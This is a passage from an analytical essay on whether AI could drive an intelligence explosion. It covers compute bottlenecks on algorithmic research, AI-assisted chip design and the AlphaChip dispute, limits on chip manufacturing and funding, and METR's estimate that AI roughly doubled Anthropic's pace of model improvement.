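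Yet Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper slope using only tiny models, so tests at several small sizes may be enough to reveal such an idea. Their task was easier, though, because they already knew which architecture had turned out better.

The finding also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past decade. If much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale, steady progress does not show that researchers managed well with fewer near-frontier experiments.

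On a fixed stock of chips, companies lose the extra gains that come from using old ideas at larger scale, but they can still gain from new ones. If the stock had been fixed at its 2023 level and nobody had yet invented the transformer, inventing it would still have brought a 352-fold gain at once. It is harder to know how often anyone, human or AI, will find another idea as good as the transformer.

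### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest is from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up experiment that kept the data and model size fixed. The highest is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which measured how quickly later models reached existing levels of capability with less computing. Anson Ho collects several estimates that fall in between:

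| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | – |
| The changes studied by Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mostly pretraining, measured on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| All stages of training (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | – | 16 to 60 |

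A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a large one, which may cut the computing power needed by a factor of 30 or more, but only after someone has built the large model. The highest figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast the most advanced models could improve with a fixed supply of chips.

Even tenfold progress per year is hard to explain through new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would mean roughly a million-fold gain. Ho points out that their designs are not different enough to account for this. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain, and larger scale some of the rest.

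The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. If developers keep making these models larger without inventing anything new, their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when Gundlach and colleagues compare them with LSTMs, but does not improve when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

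This makes the rate of algorithmic progress a poor guide to whether an explosion will happen. Faster progress raises the estimated return to research, and so the estimated strength of the feedback loop. But if some of that progress came from building bigger training runs, research effort contributed less to it, and the return to research with a fixed supply of chips is lower. Ho considers an explosion less likely than before looking into this, though the bottleneck does not seem strong enough to rule one out. Progress through better data could be an exception, since AI systems might be able to write useful training tasks without many large experiments.

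### Where the research computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The spending figures come from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its costs over time.

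Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from stock market filings that final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Of the two, only MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works.

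These are shares of spending, not of calculations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs. AI agents could probably recover some of this lost time, allowing slightly more experiments without new chips.

Whitfill and Wu assume that research computing is a third of the computing used to train published models, whereas Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs. A wrong ratio would not affect their results if it stayed the same every year, because their method depends only on changes over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

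When AI does the thinking in research, that thinking uses chips, as experiments do. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of research computing that goes to the company's internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it reached 10%. The company's use of agents, measured in tokens, rose about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI adds that these figures alone do not measure research progress.

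They do show that OpenAI considers agents worth a fast-growing share of its research computing. If the stock of chips is fixed, every chip running an agent is unavailable for experiments. A company with millions of AI agents doing research would have to decide how many to switch off to free chips for the others' experiments.

### The time a training run takes

Even with plenty of chips, a company has to wait for its training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues say large runs take three months or more, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took between 90 and 165 days.

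Suppose a new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3. Even instant research could only cut it to 3, so progress would at most double in speed unless each model also improved more on the one before it.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same base model through post-training, or by using better algorithms to shorten the training run. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold, a 90-day run takes 9 days on the same chips, but the resulting model is no more capable. A company that wants a better model has to use some of the saved time to train for longer.

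Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow an explosion or how much the workarounds can help. The limit seems less strict than the shortage of chips, because a company can use any gain in efficiency to shorten its training runs. But if each step requires a new base model, the delays make progress within days or weeks hard to imagine.

### Experiments that could settle the question

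The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labor and computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive. Using AI agents as the labor would be cheaper. At even lower cost, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

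The survey would be a useful start, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal much about the elasticity. With equal weights, it would raise output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. Agents are better suited to the test because a company can multiply their number by 100 or 1,000 while holding the chips for experiments fixed.

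Anson Ho suggests repeating the ablation experiments on larger models, which would show whether the results from tiny models extrapolate. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Those reports would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data.

Of the published experiments, those by Gundlach and colleagues come closest to testing whether thinking can replace running experiments, but they test whether gains depend on scale. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun varied agents' total budget, not how they divided it between thinking and running code. AI companies could learn more by checking, in records they probably already have, how often the ideas that won in small experiments also won in large ones.

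## AI in chip design, and the revenue that pays for chips

A company that runs short of chips for its experiments can look for better chips or buy more. AI helps design chips, and revenue from AI models pays for them. But these two feedback loops are much slower than the software loops because they depend on manufacturing chips.

### From a design to a running chip

Work on an AI chip starts with its architecture: how many arithmetic units it has, how much memory, and how data moves between them. Engineers then describe the circuits in code and run simulations to find mistakes, which they call verification. Next comes the layout, which fixes where each component sits and where the wires run. A factory builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, other plants package it with memory and test it, and a company installs it in a data center. The times below are rough, and projects differ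 a lot:

| Stage | Typical time | Where AI can help | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–9 months | Comparing designs in simulation | Predicting what AI models will need in a few years |
| Circuit design and verification | 9–18 months | Writing circuit code and tests, finding bugs | The number of cases to check |
| Layout | 3–9 months | Placing components and wires | Slow runs of the design software |
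| Manufacture | 3–5 months | Tuning machines, spotting defects | Hundreds of steps in a fixed order |
| Packaging and testing | 2–6 months | Working out why chips fail | Physical tests, and a new round of manufacture if they fail |
| Installation in large numbers | Several months to more than a year | Planning | Deliveries, buildings and power |

Some stages overlap, and a new AI chip usually takes two to three years in total. Google developed its first TPU (tensor processing unit), the ancestor of the chips that now train Gemini, in only about 15 months.

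AI helps most before manufacturing begins. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 9 to make, test and install. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 27 months to about 11. Even if design were instant, the cycle would still take 9 months.

Even a successful chip takes time to ship in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that NVIDIA sold about 6,000 of its H100 chips in the third quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The design was finished by the start of that period, so designing the chip faster would not have shortened the ramp-up.

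### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

Chip layout looks like a good job for AI because the number of possible arrangements is enormous and software can score each one. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) treats layout as a kind of board game. An agent places a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid, and other software then fills in the small logic cells around them. The agent gets a score only at the end. The score penalizes crowded wiring, densely packed cells and long wires, which use more power and delay signals.

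The agent first trained on blocks from earlier chips, so it did not start from scratch on a new one. According to the paper, the agent took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

Critics doubted the comparison. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs. A commercial layout tool usually did better, as did simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The team also found that the score the agent optimized was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who worked for the software company Synopsys, added that Google's method had used starting positions from a commercial tool.

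In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips as the original work, and had stopped training too soon. The three also said the starting positions only helped to group the small cells. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, attached a warning to it in 2023, then removed the warning and published an addendum a year later.

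The addendum named the system AlphaChip. By then Google had used it in three generations of TPU. It laid out 10 blocks of the first of these and 25 of the third, and Google reported that the wires were 3.2% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in its engineers' layouts.

Google is unlikely to have kept using a method that made its chips worse, so AlphaChip is good enough for real products. Google's continued use doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative, which is what the critics disputed. The size of the gain matters more for the feedback loop than who was right. Wires that are 6% shorter save some power and make timing requirements easier to meet, but they don't make the whole chip 6% better.

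AlphaChip also forms a rather weak loop with the models that train on TPUs, because a better Gemini does not make AlphaChip better. AlphaChip is a small specialized network that improves by training on more chip layouts.

### What general models have added

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its proposals, so a better Gemini can help design the chips that train the next one. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix multiplication unit by removing unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct and put it into an upcoming TPU. But according to the technical report, other design software that runs later in the process independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

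OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described something similar in October 2025. He said the company's models had made parts of the chip it was designing with Broadcom considerably smaller and had shortened the schedule. Brockman thought human designers could have found all the improvements, and that some were already on their lists but would have taken them another month to reach. These are gains in speed more than in ideas, but they could still add up because chip projects have deadlines and engineers never finish their lists.

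Agents can also design a whole small chip. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor described Design Conductor, an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout was for ASAP7, a model of a manufacturing process that universities use for research but no factory runs, so the processor passed its checks in simulation but could not be manufactured and tested as a physical chip. It was also far simpler than an AI chip.

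Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design from architecture to layout and so shorten the loop between chips and the models that run on them. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, less than two months after its public launch. The funding is evidence that investors have high expectations for AI chip design, but it doesn't show how well the technology works.

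A shortage of chip designs may not be holding AI back. Jon Peddie Research's *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (2026) reports that the number of AI chip suppliers has risen 267% and that investors have put more than $31 billion into them, without a matching rise in customers. Buyers want mature software and chips that a factory can deliver in large numbers, and a good design doesn't guarantee either.

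### A reliable signal that arrives late

Chip design has some of the best feedback of any of the loops. Software can prove that a simplified circuit always gives the same output as the original, and can estimate how fast the chip will run and how much power it will use. Testing the manufactured chip then shows whether it works, whatever a model predicted.

The quick checks are less reliable than the slow one. AlphaChip's score was an approximation because a full run of the layout software takes too long to repeat thousands of times. Full simulations miss problems too. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of chip projects succeeded without a second round of manufacture. That same year, NVIDIA's new Blackwell chips worked but came out of the factory with too many defects, so the company had to change the masks (the stencils that print the circuit).

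A kernel search can learn from thousands of measured results in a day, but a chip team gets one result from silicon every few months, and a set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Finished chips alone therefore give an AI system almost nothing to learn from, so it has to learn from simulations, with occasional corrections from measurements of real chips.

A chip that passes every test can still be poorly suited to the models developers want to run, because designers choose its architecture two or three years before most of the chips go into use. By then, developers may have switched to a kind of model that needs more memory and less arithmetic. Faster design would help, since designers would not have to predict so far ahead.

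### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs chips that each do more computing. In the chip production loop, AI and robots help build more chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The paper describes three possible intelligence explosions, one driven by better software alone, one by software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" one by software, chip technology and chip production together.

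The chip technology loop is quicker than the chip production loop because existing factories can often make a new design. Expanding production requires new factories, as do some technology improvements, such as smaller transistors.

So far, growth in computing power has come mainly from buying more hardware. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar and 2.5 for spending, so better hardware accounts for only about 30% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

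Two sets of figures from Epoch AI suggest that computing capacity has grown more through scale than through better chips. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose about 65% and their total computing power doubled, so each chip was about 21% more powerful on average. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, while the power capacity of its data centers rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Computing capacity grew about 16-fold and power capacity 9.5-fold, so computing per watt improved by a factor of only about 1.7 in two years.

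A single generation of chips can bring a large improvement. According to Epoch AI's dataset, an H100 does about 3.2 times as much computing as the A100 before it, for about twice the price and 1.75 times the power. A buyer with a fixed budget gets about 50% more computing, and one with a fixed power supply gets about 80% more. If AI could double these gains in each generation, the effect would soon be large, but none of the published results for AI-designed layouts or circuits comes close to that.

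### What limits production

A new factory for advanced chips takes two to four years or more to build, according to *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. The article reports that demand for TSMC's most advanced production is about three times the company's capacity, and that customers have reserved all of its newest production lines until 2028. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on more factories, but they will not relieve the present shortage.

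**Lithography machines.** Advanced chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for this, and it ships only a few dozen a year. Each machine costs around $200 million or more and depends on specialized suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors. If orders suddenly doubled, ASML would have to wait for its suppliers before it could fill them.

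**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. A gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to Huxiu. The manufacturer SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

**Power and sites.** Chips can't train models until they are installed in data centers with enough power. According to Huxiu's article, the main limit on AI's expansion was electricity for data centers in 2024 and 2025, and is chip production from 2026. Local politics can matter too. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion in American data center projects that companies have canceled over three years.

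When one of these limits is relieved, the next usually becomes the constraint. If TSMC doubled its output tomorrow, there wouldn't be enough memory for the extra processors. This is the growth-spurt problem again, except that each step here takes years.

AI can still get more out of existing factories. If it raised the share of usable chips from 60% to 80%, the same machines would produce a third more usable chips. Gains of this kind run out, though, because the share can't pass 100%. To keep the production loop going, AI would have to help build factories and machines faster, which probably requires much better robots than companies have today.

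Manufacturers also have reasons not to build as fast as they can. They have lost a lot of money on earlier booms, especially in memory. TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. A factory begun now will sell its first chips in about three years, so whoever pays for it has to believe that AI companies will still be buying then.

### How fast the supply is growing

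The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for H100s. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations, as NVIDIA had reported no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. On average, then, the installed chips provided about 1.8 times as much of this capacity per unit of raw computing power as they had a year earlier. Raw computing power is a poor measure of this capacity because running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data from memory.

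For the software loops, this means the supply of AI labor is growing faster than the supply of computing for experiments. Skeptics of a software-only explosion worry about a more severe version of this imbalance.

Supply is still well behind demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. AI companies can still expand faster than the industry as a whole, because most AI computing power probably goes to other uses (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*). A developer with enough money can outbid some of those users without waiting for a new factory.

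### How money enters the condition for acceleration

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which put loop strength at about 0.6, left money out. Their fuller model adds two kinds of path to the core loop:

- **Through training.** Better models bring in more money, which buys training compute and data, which make the next model better. This path works even if nobody discovers a new algorithm.
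- **Through research.** The money buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. They find better algorithms, which lead to better models and more money.

Progress accelerates on its own if the strengths of the core loop and these two paths add up to more than 1. Chips no longer count as an outside input here, because revenue from the loop pays for them. The model assumes that a company whose income rises 1% adds chips and data 1% faster.

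Cunningham and colleagues did not put numbers on the new terms, but their inputs allow a rough illustration. The core loop has a strength of 0.56, which is 0.44 short of 1. Let *m* be the percentage by which a company's budget rises when its effective compute rises 1%. Leaving data aside, the training path has a strength of *m*. If chips make up two-thirds of research effort, the research path has a strength of two-thirds of *m*. Together, the two paths fill the gap if *m* is above about 0.26.

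Recent growth seems to clear that threshold easily. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while effective compute has grown about tenfold. That gives an *m* of ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48, which would bring the total to about 1.4.

This number is almost certainly too high. It counts all revenue growth as the result of better models, when much of it came from new customers discovering what existing models could do. It also leaves out the wait for chips after the money is available, and it is based on a core loop estimate that was already very uncertain. Above all, *m* will not stay constant. A company's revenue can triple every year while it is small compared with the economy, but after that it can grow only as fast as AI makes the whole economy grow. The evidence that AI speeds up economic growth is weak so far. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of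 more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

The limit may not be far off. Epoch AI estimates capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If it kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would reach about $39 trillion in four years, roughly a third of what the world now produces in a year.

Falling prices also weaken the link between better AI and higher revenue. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. If the price of a task falls by 90%, customers have to buy 30 times as much for revenue to triple. So far they have. But a company whose rivals match its models quickly may pass most of its efficiency gains on to customers and keep little money for new chips.

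### Revenue and what investors expect

AI companies are currently growing faster than their revenue can fund. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Revenue covered a little under half of its costs. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) relayed a report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is a short period for judging growth.

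Anthropic's spending also shows strong demand for chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Investors cover the spending that revenue doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues note that expectations, more than current revenue, finance most of what these companies spend. Better models therefore bring in money for more chips mainly by raising investors' expectations, and revenue catches up later if those expectations were right.

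Companies have to order chips and data centers years before they can use them, so somebody has to bet on future revenue. An investor may also rationally pay for a small chance of an enormous return, because if AI started to improve itself quickly, the leading company could be worth far more than its present sales suggest. Investors who believe in a feedback loop can therefore fund the chips that the loop needs, whether or not they are right.

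Revenue is a fairly well-grounded signal, since customers pay with their own money and can stop. Expectations respond to anything that looks like progress, including a benchmark score that later proves to mean little. Revenue can also be partly circular. NVIDIA announced in September 2025 that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a large buyer of its chips. When a supplier's investment comes back as orders, the sales are weaker evidence of outside demand. Revenue figures also need careful interpretation. A figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue circulated in September 2026, and Axios later reported that it included partners' sales in full.

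The large cloud companies have long paid for data centers out of their profits, which made them less dependent on outside investors. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or spend their savings.

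### If funding slowed

Existing chips would keep running through a funding slowdown. If installed computing power grew 2.6-fold in the past year, about 62% of it is less than a year old. If sales then stayed at the past year's level, the total would still rise 62% in the next year, then 38%, then 28%, ignoring chips that wear out. Growth would slow more sharply if sales fell, but factories and data centers already under construction would soften the slowdown.

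The companies that lose money would be affected much sooner. Without money from investors, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about half to match its third-quarter revenue. It would probably keep the chips that serve paying customers and cut research spending instead.

Experiments that need large training runs would be affected most. A company might stop trying new architectures and improve the models it already has. Synthetic data generation would be affected somewhat less, since developers can produce smaller amounts or run it when customers leave chips idle. Code search might even get more attention, because it costs little and faster kernels can make up for chips the company can no longer afford.

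Chip design would react last. Teams would finish the designs they had started, but companies would order fewer new ones, and start-ups without customers would close. Factories begun during the boom would then open into a weaker market, and chips would become cheaper. A developer that had survived and kept its research going could buy them at a discount.

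## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Until late 2026, outsiders could hardly check how much AI speeds up AI research, although investors who pay for chips in the hope of a feedback loop are relying on that speedup. Companies had published figures on code and staff opinions, but these measure something slightly different. In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5.

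### Code counts and staff surveys

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but the resulting gain in output can still be modest. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding, and AI takes over four-fifths of that without using any of their time. The same work then takes 60% as long, so output rises by two-thirds. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the code, or larger, because easier coding makes new projects worthwhile. The share of code written by AI also can't pass 100%, so it will soon stop being a useful measure of further improvement.

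The amount of code per person has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa estimates from this that coding agents made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The calculation starts from the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the gain is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Other elasticities give nearly the same answer:

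| Elasticity between coding and other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

An eightfold increase in code is consistent with both an elasticity of 0.5, where coding has become so fast that researchers spend most of their time on other things, and an elasticity of 3, where they spend almost all their time coding.

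The result depends more on how valuable the code is. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output went from 2.5 times the old rate in late 2025 to 8 times two quarters later, when AI was already writing most of the code. But people also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool built at METR that diagrams all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

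Survey estimates of the gain from AI depend on how the question is worded. In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The extra tasks people do with AI are probably less important. People can also misjudge their own speed. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, which is less of a problem at Anthropic in 2026.

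METR's May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

Staff reported a fourfold gain in the later survey, but it is unclear what "fourfold" meant to them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition, under which Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. Staff may have meant something looser, such as how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without AI.

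### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving as well as how busy Anthropic's staff were. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

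The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

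Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one. METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean the acceleration is smaller than the headline figure. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

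METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

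Outsiders can't check much of this. They have a fairly detailed case for the doubling but almost none for the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, since details of what speeds up research would help a competitor. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely and could say which conclusions depended on redacted material, but it also notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

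Anthropic also has conflicting incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress could attract both investors and regulators.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more cautious, describing a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had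 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Did AI cause the change?

The timing is consistent with explanations that have little to do with AI-driven research. The writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same transition later.

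This would explain the beginning of the acceleration well, and METR also thinks non-AI factors mattered then. It explains less clearly why the fast pace would have continued for a year. The reason may be that reinforcement learning keeps delivering gains at a steady, faster rate, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. METR attributes the continuation mostly to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

Anthropic also released Mythos, a larger model family, during this period. A bigger model can raise the score in one jump without any change in the pace of research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope.

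Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single step up at Mythos and no other change. Including unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend, and recent additions raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

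### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if models are improving twice as fast, the people building them must be working much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

First, capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute. To double the total growth rate, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

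Second, algorithmic progress takes both researchers' labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so research output rises with the square root of labor. On these assumptions, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips grew fast enough to offset this. After several months at the higher pace, AI has to give researchers an even larger boost to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up at about tenfold, but warns that it could be much higher or lower.

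A tenfold speed-up means each researcher gets ten days' work done each day, in everything from coding to reading. This helps more than hiring nine extra people per researcher, because a team of ten spends time coordinating and some work can't be divided. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold with internal models, which gives the tenfold figure some support, though similar reports have been unreliable before.

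The answer depends heavily on the first number. This table follows the first two steps, with compute and algorithms contributing equally to past growth:

| Speed-up of capabilities due to AI | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.72 (80% of METR's main acceleration) | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

If the true speed-up is 1.4, which METR found when it included other developers, researchers need to be only about three times as fast to produce it. That is close to Kwa's estimate from code output in the spring. Calculating researchers' speed-up from the speed-up in capabilities magnifies any error in the index.

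The assumption about experiment compute matters as much. If labor's weight were 0.55, as in an estimate by Greenblatt that Kwa cites, researchers would have to speed up 7-fold, rather than 9-fold, to triple algorithmic progress. If the weight were a third, they would have to speed up 27-fold. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labor could triple progress, because a fixed supply of experiments would cap the gain at 2-fold. So if AI labor did triple algorithmic progress, experiment compute is less of a bottleneck than some skeptics believe.

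Cotra's third step may be too small. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, efficiency used to grow threefold a year, and keeping up a given pace required research effort to rise in proportion to efficiency. Half a year at twice the old pace leaves efficiency about 1.7 times as high as it would have been. Keeping up that pace then takes 1.7 times as much effort, which requires three times as much labor, so the fourfold speed-up would have to become 12-fold. At three times the old pace over the same half year, the ninefold speed-up would have to become 81-fold. Nobody believes Anthropic's researchers work 81 times as fast, so either progress has probably accelerated less than threefold, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than the calibration assumes.

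### What the doubling does to the estimate of loop strength

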